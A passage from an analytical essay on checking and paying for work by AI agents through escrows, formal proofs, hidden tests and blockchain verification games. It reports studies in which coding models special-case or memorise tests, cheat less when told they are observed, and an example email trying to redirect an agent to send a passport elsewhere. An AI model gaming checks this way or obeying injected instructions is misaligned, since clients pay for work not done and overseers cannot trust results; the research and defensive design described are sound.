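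Written terms therefore leave gaps, and someone has to decide what happens in them. In Grossman and Hart's account, the owner of the assets involved decides. Under an escrow with a fixed test, the provider decides, since every deliverable that passes earns the same payment and the provider chooses which one to hand over. Firms often deal with gaps by renegotiating, and Tomašev and colleagues want contracts between agents to allow for this when something unforeseen happens. But a client that discovers a gap by reading the finished work is usually too late, because the escrow has already released payment.

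In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a further problem that arises when a test covers only part of a job. Suppose the dataset costs the provider 50 USDC to produce and the report costs 30, and the contract tests only the dataset. A provider that does both properly makes a profit of 20 USDC, while one that submits two pages of filler as the report makes 50. Paying for the measured part of a job draws effort away from the rest, so the report may turn out worse than if the client had set no test.

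Holmström and Milgrom suggest weakening the incentive by paying a flat salary and relying on employees to do a reasonable amount of everything. This suits employees better than unknown agents, who could take a flat fee and disappear. Another remedy is to give the measurable and unmeasurable work to different people. The client could put 60 USDC into a tested escrow for the dataset and hire someone else with a good reputation to write the report. The report would be no easier to judge, but the dataset's test would no longer draw effort away from it.

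An acceptance test that checks only whether code functions can miss security flaws. In a security benchmark, Compagna (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 on fixing 200 real software vulnerabilities. Its code passed the functional tests in 59.8% of cases and the security tests in 19.0%, so at least two in five of its fixes passed the functional tests but failed the security tests. The model had no payment at stake, so these figures don't measure the effect of incentives.

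### A proof before every action

An acceptance test looks at the result once the work is over. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a system that also checks every action before it happens:

1. The client and provider sign a contract in a formal language. It contains clauses that must hold throughout, a goal that earns the payment, and usually a deadline.
2. The provider's agent works inside the Airlock, a sealed software environment that holds the escrow. The agent can affect the outside world only through tools listed in the contract, such as one for booking hotels.
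3. Each time the agent wants to use a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the clauses will still hold. The Airlock itself works out the statement to prove, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one.
4. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is wrong, nothing happens and the agent receives an error message.
5. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock releases the payment without asking the client. If the deadline comes first, the client gets a refund.

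In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The Airlock holds the agency's fee of 300 EUR, and the contract expires after 30 days. The clauses are predicates, statements that are true or false of the Airlock's current records:

- spent ≤ 2000 EUR
- passport recipients ⊆ {consulate}
- rating(*h*) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel *h*

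The goal is also a predicate, which is true when the records show a granted visa and a confirmed booking for each of the three nights.

Let *C*(*s*) mean that all the clauses hold in state *s*. Before a tool runs, the agent must prove *C*(*s*′) for every state *s*′ that the tool could lead to under an agreed model of what it does. The proof must cover every starting state that fits what the agent can see. The model must also allow at least one outcome, because otherwise an action the model didn't cover would pass trivially.

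In an illustrative session, the agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays it a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the statement that the agent has to prove is false and the booking fails. The agent requests a rating twice and gets a 5 both times, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address. Sending it fails because only the consulate is an approved recipient. The Airlock stops both actions without having to recognise a conflict of interest or a malicious email. The agent then tries to collect its fee while the visa is still pending, and the request fails. Once the visa arrives, the same request succeeds and the agency gets its 300 EUR.

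Fixed rules could also block bad bookings, but they are often stricter than necessary. A limit of 600 EUR a night would keep the trip within budget, but it would also forbid one night at 900 EUR followed by two at 500 EUR, which costs only 1,900 EUR in total. With proofs, the agent can follow any plan it can justify.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious, and that the Airlock pays the fee only when the goal holds. These theorems are about the Airlock's records, and extending them to actual hotels and visas requires two more assumptions. "Fidelity" means that the records describe the world correctly and continue to do so. "Adequacy" means that if the records are correct and satisfy the contract, the parties have what they wanted.

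A signed confirmation shows that the booking service sent it, but the hotel might still cancel the room. To conclude that the family has somewhere to sleep, Ciliberto and colleagues have to assume that hotels honour each confirmation until it expires. This is the oracle problem again, and a proof cannot solve it. The contract's terms can also be inadequate. A contract might require a flight and a hotel but not require that their dates and cities match, so the agent could earn its fee by booking an unusable trip. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using software to search for absurd results that satisfy a draft contract, so that the parties can correct it before signing.

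The hotel ratings again require a judge. Where no formula exists, the parties appoint an "expert", here a language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as true. The agent can then prove that a hotel scored at least 7, but not that it is pleasant to stay in. A hotel could also write its description to get a higher score from the model.

A provider that cannot find a proof before the deadline goes unpaid, even if its work is sound. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often this would happen or how much it would cost to write the contracts. They distinguish their system from a smart contract because it controls actions outside a blockchain, though a blockchain could carry the payment. Proofs would add little for the 100 USDC dataset, because a program can check every row. They would be more useful if the client were buying a cleaning program to use on future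 tables, because a proof could cover all of those tables, while tests could try the program on only some.

### VCAP: checks with a human fallback

*Verified Commerce for Agent Protocols* (VCAP; Stone, 2026) takes a less mathematical approach. It sets out messages and rules that a marketplace could use to hold a payment, have the work checked and settle the transaction. The September 2026 document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. It is an individual submission, not an adopted standard, and expires on 8 March 2027.

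The client and provider agree on a price, a description of the work and a way to check it, and the marketplace holds the client's money. When the provider delivers, the marketplace sends a verifier the criteria to check. The verifier returns a pass or a fail, with a log of its steps and a digital signature. The marketplace then pays the provider if the work passed or refunds the client if it failed.

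If the verifier doesn't answer in time (30 minutes by default), the money stays in escrow and a human reviewer decides. This is fairer than the automatic refund in ERC-8183, because neither side gains from the verifier's silence. But somebody has to pay the reviewer, and the draft sets no deadline for the decision. The draft also lets a verifier report an internal error but doesn't specify what then happens to the money.

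The simplest check in VCAP is to open a web page and look for an agreed phrase. A page containing only that phrase would pass. The draft also permits stronger verifiers, including language models and people.

The provider can influence the check as well. Its delivery message may include instructions for the verifier, such as which page to open and which phrase to expect, and the draft has no rule for resolving conflicts with the client's instructions. Another option in the same message, "auto_approve", skips the automated check and relies on the provider's word, so a marketplace for strangers would have to disable it.

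Stone acknowledges that a marketplace running its own verifier has a conflict of interest, because it effectively controls who gets paid. The draft recommends but does not require supporting verifiers that both sides choose.

### Writing a test for the dataset

Suppose the client's messy table lists 10,000 orders from 2025. Some orders appear twice, dates come in several formats, and the names of regions contain spelling mistakes. A reasonable client might write these acceptance criteria:

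1. The file has exactly four columns: order number, date, region and amount.
2. No cell is empty.
3. Every order number is a whole number, and none appears twice.
4. Every date is a real date in 2025, in the same format.
5. Every region is North, South, East or West.
6. Every amount is a positive number with two decimal places.
7. The file has between 9,000 and 10,000 rows.

A provider could meet all seven criteria without opening the client's table, because they describe a clean table but none refers to the client's data. A few lines of code would produce 9,000 rows numbered from 1 to 9,000, each recording an order for 1.00 from the North on 1 January.

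An eighth criterion would exclude this file:

8. The file contains every order in the original table that has all four entries, and no other orders. Each entry matches the original after the conversions on an agreed list, such as "Nrth" to "North".

This has the same role as the rule that a sorted list must contain exactly the elements of the input. But to apply criterion 8, the test has to convert every original entry and compare the result with the provider's. If the list of conversions is complete, the test does the cleaning itself, and the client could run it instead of hiring anyone.

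The client needs a provider when it can't write the whole list. For instance, 03/04/2025 could be a day in March or in April, and someone may have to look at the neighbouring orders to decide. The client could work out the right answers for a random sample of 50 orders and test only those. If a fraction *e* of the provider's rows is wrong, the chance that the sample contains no errors is about (1 − *e*)^50. A dataset with 10% of its rows wrong would pass about 0.5% of the time, and one with 1% wrong would pass about 60% of the time. The test therefore catches fraud and gross carelessness but often misses occasional mistakes. It works only if the provider doesn't know which orders are in the sample.

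### Why the report is harder

A program can do little more with the report than count its pages and check its figures against the dataset. The report has no equivalent of the eighth criterion to rule out useless versions.

Suppose sales seem to fall in April because the largest region failed to upload half its orders. One agent reports that demand fell and supports this with correct totals, while a more careful agent notices the missing orders and reports them. Both reports would pass a test that checks their figures against the dataset. The client could add a requirement to mention the missing orders only if the client already knew about them, and it commissioned the report to find such problems.

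The client may not recognise the poor report as poor even after reading it. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for evaluating platforms where agents do professional work for outside clients, points out that a report full of charts may rest on an unsuitable analysis, and that a client without expertise may be unable to judge it. Grossman, Hart and Moore's distinction assumes that the parties can see the quality but can't prove it, whereas such a client can't see it.

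### Passing without doing the work

Coding agents provide the best evidence of how often AI systems exploit a test, because programmers already judge code by running tests on it. In 2025 Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini introduced ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks with tests that contradict the written instructions. No program that follows the instructions can pass, so an agent that passes must have cheated.

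*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used some of these tasks in November 2026 to study three newer Claude models. Half of the impossible tasks had tests with one wrong expected answer, and the other half had tests that contradicted each other.

| Model | Passed with one wrong answer | Passed, all impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
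| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |

In every cheat, the model wrote code that treated the tested case as an exception. Such code cannot satisfy tests that contradict each other, and no model passed any of those. Sonnet, the middle model in ability, cheated far more than the other two, so cheating did not simply rise or fall with ability. Models did not always cheat as a last resort, since in 16 of the 55 cheats that Ghosh analysed, the model had written the exception before running any tests.

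Sonnet cheated much less often when one sentence was added to its instructions. On the same 60 tasks, it cheated 22 times with no added sentence, 8 times when told that an AI would review its work, and 6 times when told that a person would. It also cheated 6 times when told "This session is recorded", and once when plainly told not to special-case the tests. Its results on ordinary tasks hardly changed, although Ghosh tried only 30 of these.

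The effect of such instructions varies between models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of results published by Anthropic, reports reward-hacking rates on impossible coding problems of 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview. An instruction not to cheat lowered these to 37.5% and 20.0%. In an escrow, the provider controls its own agent's instructions. The client can put a warning in the job description, but Ghosh did not test whether that works equally well.

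Most paid jobs are possible, so these rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary work. But agents also pass tests without doing the whole job when they could do it honestly. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. For a database, one visible test might check sorting and another filtering, while a hidden test would check both at once.

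Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests were often much lower. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. The gap also grew with the size of the job. In tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the worst gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, meaning the program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had simply memorised the test inputs.

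Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference "reward hacking", but that term is too broad, because an agent that builds two working features and fails to connect them may have made an honest mistake. An escrow that ran only the visible tests would still pay for both that mistake and the memorised answers.

Cheating has also made some models hard to measure. METR, which estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete, could not produce a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, counting the runs in which the model cheated as successes raised the estimate about tenfold, to more than 270 hours. R&D World reports that METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model. OpenAI has since tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6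 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model can stay within its authorised target and still write code that exploits a test.

### Hidden tests and who writes them

One defence is to hide some of the tests. A provider cannot memorise answers it hasn't seen, and code that makes an exception for one visible case will usually fail on others. To be fair to honest providers, hidden tests must not add requirements. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tested only combinations that the written specification already required.

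Anyone can read tests stored in a smart contract on a public blockchain, so the client should record only a hash of them before the work starts and reveal the tests after delivery. If the client never reveals them, the contract should pay the provider, since otherwise the client could get a refund by withholding the tests.

Hidden tests also lose their value if the provider can keep trying. Each rejection reveals some information, and a patient provider could adjust its work until it passed. VCAP prevents this by returning the original verdict if a provider submits again for the same escrow, but this also denies a second chance to an honest provider with a small formatting error.

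Good hidden tests take a lot of work to produce. The tasks in SpecBench have an average of 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. Each also comes with a complete solution, averaging 19,500 lines, which shows that an honest program can pass. A client that needed all this for a single job would have to get the job done once before it could check another provider's work. The effort makes more sense if many providers attempt the same task, or if the client orders similar work often and can keep the tests secret.

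Leaving out the model solution is risky because mistakes in tests are common enough to matter. Ghosh found a supposedly sound task whose visible test contradicted its instructions, and three runs wrote code to fit the test. An escrow that relies on such a test pays only the providers who exploit it, leaving honest ones unpaid. A client could also deliberately include a wrong answer, reject everyone's work and keep the work without paying. Recording a hash does not prevent this, because the client can commit to a wrong answer in advance as easily as a right one.

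It may be better for both sides to approve an independent test writer, who would have no reason to make the tests too easy or too hard. But the writer would have to understand the job well enough to solve at least part of it, and might charge accordingly. The writer could also sell the hidden answers to the provider. This risk is much like that of a bribed evaluator and calls for similar bonds.

A cheaper approach is to ask the provider what it did. In the study by Ghosh, the models reported all 55 cheats when asked for a final report, although Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of theirs beforehand. But the models faced no penalty for doing so, and a provider whose payment depended on the answer could tell its agent to leave the cheats out. A language model that read the code and the record of the work also caught all 55, while a set of fixed rules caught only 27. Using such a model would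 make the escrow depend again on a judge that a provider could try to manipulate.

Tomašev and colleagues expect some tasks to be too small to justify the cost of negotiating, contracting and checking, and the 100 USDC job is close to that limit. Checking 50 orders by hand at a minute each would take 50 minutes. That may be worthwhile for the dataset, but no similar sample of right answers exists for the report.

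## Truebit and its successors: challenging a wrong computation

A smart contract could check a computation by running it again, but on Ethereum this costs too much for all but tiny programs. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) notes that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 integer matrices would use over 3 billion gas. That is about 36,000 times as much as a plain approval under ERC-8183, and more than fits in one block.

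In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) proposed a cheaper method in which the contract runs at most one step of the program. In their system, Truebit, the provider posts a result and a deposit. Anyone who runs the same program and gets a different result can post a deposit too and challenge the provider's result. If nobody challenges it within a set period, called the challenge window, the contract accepts the result and pays. If somebody does, the two sides play a "verification game" that narrows their disagreement to one step, which the contract then runs.

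### Halving the dispute

Suppose the client already has a data-cleaning program and hires a provider to run it on a large table. The program takes 1,048,576 (2^20) steps. The computer's state after each step is the complete contents of its memory. The provider and a challenger agree on the starting state, because the client specified the program and the table, but they disagree about the final state.

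In each round, they compare their states halfway through the disputed stretch. If the states match, they carry on with the second half. If the states differ, they carry on with the first half. Suppose the provider went wrong at step 700,000:

| Round | Midpoint | Do the states match? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Yes | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | No | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Yes | 131,072 |
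| 4 | 720,896 | No | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | Yes | 1 |

Both sides now accept the state after step 699,999 and disagree about the state after step 700,000. The contract runs step 700,000, and whoever gave the wrong state loses.

A dishonest provider ends up defending a single wrong step, however it responds to the midpoints along the way. If it accepts a correct midpoint, it still has to get from there to its false final state. If it rejects the midpoint, it has to reach a false state in half as many steps. Either way, the disputed stretch still begins with a correct state and ends with a false one. The same reasoning protects an honest provider from a false challenge. Anyone who misses a deadline for replying loses at once.

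A computer's memory is far too large to post on a blockchain, so the two sides instead post the root of a Merkle tree, a single hash built from the hashes of all the pieces of memory. For the last step, they supply only the few pieces that the step uses, each with a short proof that it belongs to the agreed state. They can also save time by posting more states per round. With *c* states per round, a program of *t* steps takes about log *t* / log *c* rounds, so if they post ten states at a time, they can settle a dispute over a million steps in about six rounds.

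A challenger who loses forfeits its deposit, and half of it goes to the provider. If the challenger wins, the client gets a refund and the challenger receives at most half of the provider's deposit. The rest goes into a common fund, because otherwise a provider could submit a wrong answer, challenge it from a second account and get its whole deposit back.

Teutsch and Reitwießner credit the basic idea to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, who devised it for clients that send the same job to several cloud companies. It is now well established in systems that process Ethereum transactions more cheaply outside the main blockchain. Two of these systems, Arbitrum and Optimism, use such protocols, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

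### Why checking doesn't pay

The game catches a wrong result only if somebody else runs the program, and that costs money. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) described this problem among miners, who compete to add blocks of transactions to a blockchain, and called it the verifier's dilemma. Miners are supposed to check each other's blocks, but nobody pays them for it, and a miner who spends a long time checking falls behind in adding the next block. Rational miners therefore skip the check, which lets invalid blocks through. Teutsch and Reitwießner attribute a July 2015 split in the Bitcoin network to the verifier's dilemma.

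Paying checkers for each fraud they find does not remove the dilemma, because "if cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police," as a post on an Ethereum research forum, *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, puts it.

Game theorists study this situation as an inspection game. Let *c* be the cost of checking a result, *R* the reward for catching a fraud and *p* the probability that the provider cheats. A checker earns *pR* − *c* on average from checking and nothing from staying idle, so it breaks even when

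p = c/R.

The only stable outcome is for providers to cheat with probability *c*/*R*, where *c* is the cost of checking and *R* is the reward for catching a fraud. If they cheat less often, checking loses money, so nobody checks and cheating is safe. If they cheat more often, everyone checks and cheating loses money. When rerunning the cleaning program costs 1 USDC and catching a fraud pays 50 USDC, providers will cheat on 2% of jobs. A reward of 500 USDC would lower this to 0.2%, but no finite reward would bring it to zero.

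Conway and colleagues solve a slightly more general version, in which an undetected fraud also costs the checker *L*. The cheating rate is then *c*/(*R* + *L*). A client who would lose 100 USDC to a fraud has more reason to check than a stranger. With the same cost and reward, checking breaks even for that client when providers cheat on only 0.67% of jobs.

The rate of checking must also leave the provider indifferent between cheating and running the program. Conway and colleagues find that this rate is (*B* + *c*)/(*B* + *S*), where *c* is the cost of running the program, *S* is the provider's stake and *B* is any extra gain from an undetected fraud. (The printed theorem has a different denominator, but its proof supports this one.) If the program costs 1 USDC to run, cheating brings no extra gain and the stake is 100 USDC, checkers will check 1% of the jobs, so 99% of the frauds succeed.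 Raising the stake to 1,000 USDC while keeping the reward at 50 does not reduce cheating. Providers still cheat on 2% of the jobs, because checkers respond to the higher stake by checking only 0.1%.

Real providers may be more honest than this model assumes, or have reputations to protect. But adding checkers helps less than it seems to. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten checkers has an even chance of being malicious, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest. That checker must still bother to check, though, and it may reasonably expect the others to do so. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) proves that a group of purely self-interested checkers has no stable arrangement in which each follows a fixed plan, so their checking is always partly a matter of chance.

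### Planted errors and jackpots

Checkers break even only if at least *c*/*R* of the results are wrong. Truebit supplies wrong results on purpose, about once in every thousand jobs, and pays a jackpot to whoever reports one. The procedure has to keep checkers from knowing which results are wrong:

1. Before taking any jobs, the provider chooses a secret random number and publishes its hash.
2. After running the program, it publishes the hashes of two answers, one right and one wrong.
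3. The next block on the blockchain supplies a second random number. The two numbers together determine whether the provider must put forward the wrong answer, and only the provider can work this out.
4. Checkers decide whether to challenge the answer that the provider puts forward.
5. The provider reveals its secret number. If the error was a planted one, the challengers share the jackpot and the client receives the right answer.

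If a check costs 1 USDC and one result in a thousand contains a planted error, the jackpot must be at least 1,000 USDC for a checker to break even. Since Truebit never pays out more than a third of its fund at once, the fund must hold at least 3,000 USDC. The money comes from a tax on clients, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the computation. A client whose program costs 1 USDC to run would pay another 5 to 50 USDC in tax.

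The tax is so high partly because one checker is not enough. Each additional report of an error halves the payout per report, a rule meant to stop checkers from claiming several shares. Teutsch and Reitwießner consider an attacker who exploits this rule by reporting a planted error a hundred times under different names. The honest checkers then receive almost nothing and may leave, which lets the attacker submit a false result that nobody checks. To defend against this, Teutsch and Reitwießner have checkers pick jobs at random. With an average of five honest checkers per job, at least one will check the false result more than 99% of the time. But five challengers would each get at most a sixteenth of the full jackpot, so the jackpot would have to be at least 16,000 USDC for all of them to break even.

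The paper also lists weaknesses that other people found, with repairs. Zack Lawrence pointed out that a provider could publish its secret number early, revealing that the job had no planted error, and then nobody would check it. The repair takes away the provider's deposit and gives half to whoever reports the leak. Sina Habibian and Harley Swick noticed that a provider with a planted error could submit two wrong answers, because nobody would have a reason to check the second. Checkers must now say which of the two they dispute before they know which one the provider has put forward. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of the jackpots the "Achilles' heel" of the system.

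Truebit also needs a fair price for computation. Otherwise, a client could offer so little for a difficult job that no honest checker would look at it, then submit a false answer under another name. The blockchain doesn't record what an hour of computing costs, so Truebit depends on an oracle for the price, which its designers planned to update by hand at first.

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) objects that a checker may still be tempted to do nothing. It proposes hiring several providers for each job and starting a verification game if their answers differ. Each provider must submit evidence that it ran the program independently, so none can earn anything by staying silent. This would probably be cheaper than Truebit's tax, since three providers cost only three times as much as one.

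Conway and colleagues penalise checkers who fail to check instead of rewarding those who find errors. The provider first publishes only a hash of its answer combined with its own address. Each registered checker hashes the answer with its own address in the same way, and must reply if the result falls below a threshold. A checker who hasn't run the program can't tell whether it has to reply. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of having to reply, multiplied by the penalty for not replying, is greater than the cost of the check. In their example, a model run costs $0.001, one checker in a thousand must reply and the penalty is $1. The expected penalty then only equals the cost of checking, so the penalty would need to be slightly higher. The scheme would also add about $0.002 per request, twice the cost of the run itself. And a group of checkers could run the program once and share the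 answer. *It Takes Two* (2024) similarly distinguishes lazy checkers from dishonest ones, and finds that planted errors work well for checkers who are lazy but honest.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds random audits, which clients pay for through their fees, so that the system doesn't rely on volunteers. If audits and challenges together cover 5% of jobs and cheating saves 1 USDC, a penalty of just over 20 USDC makes cheating unprofitable. This assumes that most auditors are honest. An auditor who approves every result without running the computation would collect the same fee for less work, so auditors may face the same dilemma.

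### The same model on different chips

The verification game depends on two honest people getting exactly the same result when they run the same program. With language models they often don't, because computers round decimal numbers and the order of addition can therefore change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

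Graphics chips keep more digits, but they have the same problem. They split long sums among many small processors and combine the parts in an order that depends on the chip's design, its memory and its software. Yao and colleagues note that even one chip may give slightly different results on repeated runs. The differences are typically between a millionth and a hundred-thousandth in the models they tested, but any difference changes the hash of the state. An honest provider could therefore lose its deposit because a challenger used a different chip. A small difference can also change which of two almost equally likely words a model picks, after which the rest of the text may be different.

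opML avoids the problem by using fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of decimal places, and software that performs each calculation identically on every machine. This may make the model slightly less accurate. The provider runs a fast version of the program, and the parties use a slower version, made up of simple instructions, only if there is a dispute. They first find the disputed operation in the model and then the disputed instruction within it, so they never have to run the whole model in the slow version, which can use only 4 gigabytes of memory. Conway and colleagues report running a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on an ordinary computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

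*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), from Gensyn, a company working on ways to verify machine learning done on other people's computers, keeps ordinary decimal numbers but fixes the order of the additions. Its software, RepOps, lets a chip do many sums at once but makes it add the terms within each sum in sequence. The client hires at least two providers, and a referee compares their results. If they differ, the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and reruns only that. The client gets the right answer if at least one provider is honest, but a wrong answer can go undetected if all of them are dishonest.

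Fixing the order slows the chips down. On an A100, a chip designed for data centres, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 58% longer to produce output and 67% longer to train. On the older and smaller T4, the figures were 218% and 374%. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, took 98% longer to produce output and 126% longer to fine-tune on an A100 with more memory. All these tests used 32-bit numbers and a single chip, although many models now run at lower precision and across several chips. The client must also pay for at least two runs. Two runs of the largest model, each taking 98% longer, would use about four times the computing time of one ordinary run.

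TAO accepts small differences between results from different chips instead of eliminating them. Before anyone uses a model, its owner runs it on several types of chip, records how far the results of each operation differ and sets a tolerance at three times the largest differences. A challenger can start a dispute only if the provider's result falls outside the tolerance. The two sides then narrow the dispute to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. If the result of that operation differs by more than rounding could explain, a mathematical proof settles the dispute. If the difference is smaller, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the difference is within the recorded tolerance.

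The committee is necessary because rounding errors are usually much smaller than the worst case. For the language models that Yao and colleagues tested, the proven limits were 100 to 1,000 times looser than the recorded tolerances. They tried to exploit both by altering a model's internal values just enough to change its answer. Up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, succeeded within the proven limits, while none succeeded within the recorded tolerances. Honest runs on 1,000 inputs set off no false disputes. But the stricter check works only if most of the committee is honest, so TAO requires some of the trust that the verification game was meant to remove. A new type of chip could also cause false disputes until someone measures how it rounds.

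| Design | How it treats rounding | Largest language model reported | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| opML | Uses arithmetic that is identical on every machine | 7 billion parameters | Fits in 32 GB of memory |
| Verde | Fixes the order of additions | 8 billion parameters | 98% more time to run, plus a second provider |
| TAO | Accepts differences within a tolerance | 8 billion parameters | 0.3% more time to run |

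TAO's low overhead figure covers only the provider's normal work. A challenger must first rerun the model to find an error, and the dispute then takes the challenger between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as another run. Posting a result uses about 226,000 units of gas, and a full dispute of 11 to 13 rounds uses about 2 million. That is a small amount for a dispute about a model of that size, since checking the hash of a 42,000-byte document inside an ERC-8183 contract uses nearly as much. But the language-model tests covered only the prediction of a single word or part of a word. A two-page report takes hundreds of such predictions, and the parties would first have to find the one where their results diverged.

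All three designs only work if someone else can run the model. This suits open models, whose parameters anyone can download. If a provider's agent uses a company's private model, an outside challenger cannot repeat the run.

### Waiting for the money

Under TAO, the escrow pays the provider if the challenge window ends without a dispute, whereas under ERC-8183 the payment is refunded if the evaluator doesn't respond. An honest provider under TAO therefore doesn't depend on an evaluator to respond, but it has to wait for the window to end even when nobody doubts its work.

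*Fortytwo* (2025), which proposes a rival way of checking models, gives seven days as the typical window for opML and describes this as too long for most practical uses. Suppose a provider completes ten jobs a day, each paying 100 USDC and requiring a 100 USDC deposit. With a seven-day window, it would always have 7,000 USDC in unpaid fees and another 7,000 USDC in locked deposits. A large company could afford this more easily than a new agent with little money.

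The challenge window could be shorter for small jobs. It must give a checker enough time to obtain the data, rerun the program and post a challenge to the blockchain, even if the network is busy or an attacker is trying to block it. A few hours might be enough for a program that runs in minutes. But a short window makes fraud more likely to go unchallenged, and clients would have to judge how long is safe.

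Disputes add further delay. If each side has an hour for every reply, a game of 20 rounds with two replies per round can last 40 hours. Conway and colleagues allow for several dishonest challengers who start disputes one after another. Five of them could delay an honest provider's payment for more than eight days, although each would lose its deposit. A client who wanted to put pressure on a small provider might accept losing those deposits.

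### What the winner has proved

A provider that wins the game has shown that the agreed program, given the agreed input, produces this output. Like any proof of execution, this does not show that the output is good. If the job was to run a language model on the instruction "write a two-page report on these data", winning shows only that the model wrote this report.

The game is more useful for acceptance tests that cost too much to run inside a contract, such as comparing a large dataset with the client's original table. The provider could claim that the dataset passes, and the contract would run one step of the test only if someone disputed the claim. This would settle, at a manageable cost, whether the dataset meets the written criteria, even if the provider cleaned it by hand.

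Challengers need the data as well as the program. Teutsch and Reitwießner require any outside data to be stored publicly and permanently, which many clients would not accept for their sales records. If an agent searches the web, a second run may find different information because pages change. The provider would have to save everything its agent read, and the game could not show that the saved pages were genuine.

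No agent escrow appears to release payments through a step-by-step game of this kind yet. Yao and colleagues ran TAO's contracts on a test network, and Arun and colleagues left a blockchain version of Verde's referee to future work. BNB Chain's agent escrow also accepts claims that nobody disputes, but it sends disputes to a vote of token holders. EigenAI has a committee rerun the whole model and confiscate the stake of any operator it catches cheating. *Fortytwo* reports that ORA, a service based on opML, has processed millions of model runs without a successful attack. This is some evidence that the method works in practice, but successful attacks could have gone unnoticed if few people were checking.

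## EigenAI: staked operators and repeated runs of the model

Truebit and its successors narrow a dispute to one small step so that a contract can settle it. EigenAI, a service from Eigen Labs, instead has a committee rerun the whole language model. If the committee gets a different output, the operator that originally ran the model loses part of its stake.

Eigen Labs launched the service at the end of September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *EigenCloud launches platform for ‘verifiable’ AI infrastructure* (2025). *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes the full design. The stakes come from EigenLayer. People who have already staked ether, Ethereum's currency, to help run Ethereum can use EigenLayer to pledge the same stake to other services.

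### From request to settlement

1. The client signs a request that fixes everything that could affect the output. This includes the model, the software version, the type of chip and the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices.
2. The operator runs the model, encrypts the request and the output, and posts them to a public data store. It adds a signed receipt containing a hash of each.
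3. A challenge window opens. Anyone can request a light audit, in which a few randomly chosen verifiers rerun the request. A light audit cannot lead directly to a penalty.
4. Anyone who disputes the output can file a full challenge on the blockchain. EigenVerify, the network of verifiers, then draws a committee at random, with larger stakes giving better odds.
5. Each member reruns the request in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can decrypt the data without showing it to the computer's owner. The member then votes on whether the two outputs match, byte for byte.
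6. If at least two-thirds of the votes say that they match, the output stands. Otherwise the operator loses stake, and the output that most of the committee obtained replaces the disputed one.

The enclaves remove one of Truebit's drawbacks, since a client can have a result checked without publishing its sales records.

One share of the slashed stake goes to the challenger and another to the verifiers. The rest goes to EigenLayer's treasury or is destroyed. EigenLayer's participants set the shares by vote. The stake is slashed only if the committee convicts, so verifiers have a financial reason to convict. The sample code for ERC-8183 creates the opposite incentive, because it pays the evaluator only for approving.

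EigenCloud's blog post *Deterministic Inference Is Here* describes EigenAI as live. But according to the company's *EigenAI Overview*, access is available only on request and only to open models, and EigenCloud's *EigenVerify Overview* describes the network of verifiers as a preview. There is therefore little or no public record by which to judge the committees.

### Getting the same output twice

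A byte-for-byte comparison is fair only if honest operators and verifiers always get the same output, but different chips round numbers differently. EigenAI therefore requires the operator and the verifiers to use the same model of chip, with the same drivers and software. It also fixes the order in which the chip adds numbers.

Alves and colleagues tested whether repeated runs give the same output, using 1,000 prompts on two separate machines with H100 chips. All 10,000 runs gave matching hashes. The outputs also stayed the same when the machines were busy with other work. None of the outputs from an H100 matched those from an older A100.

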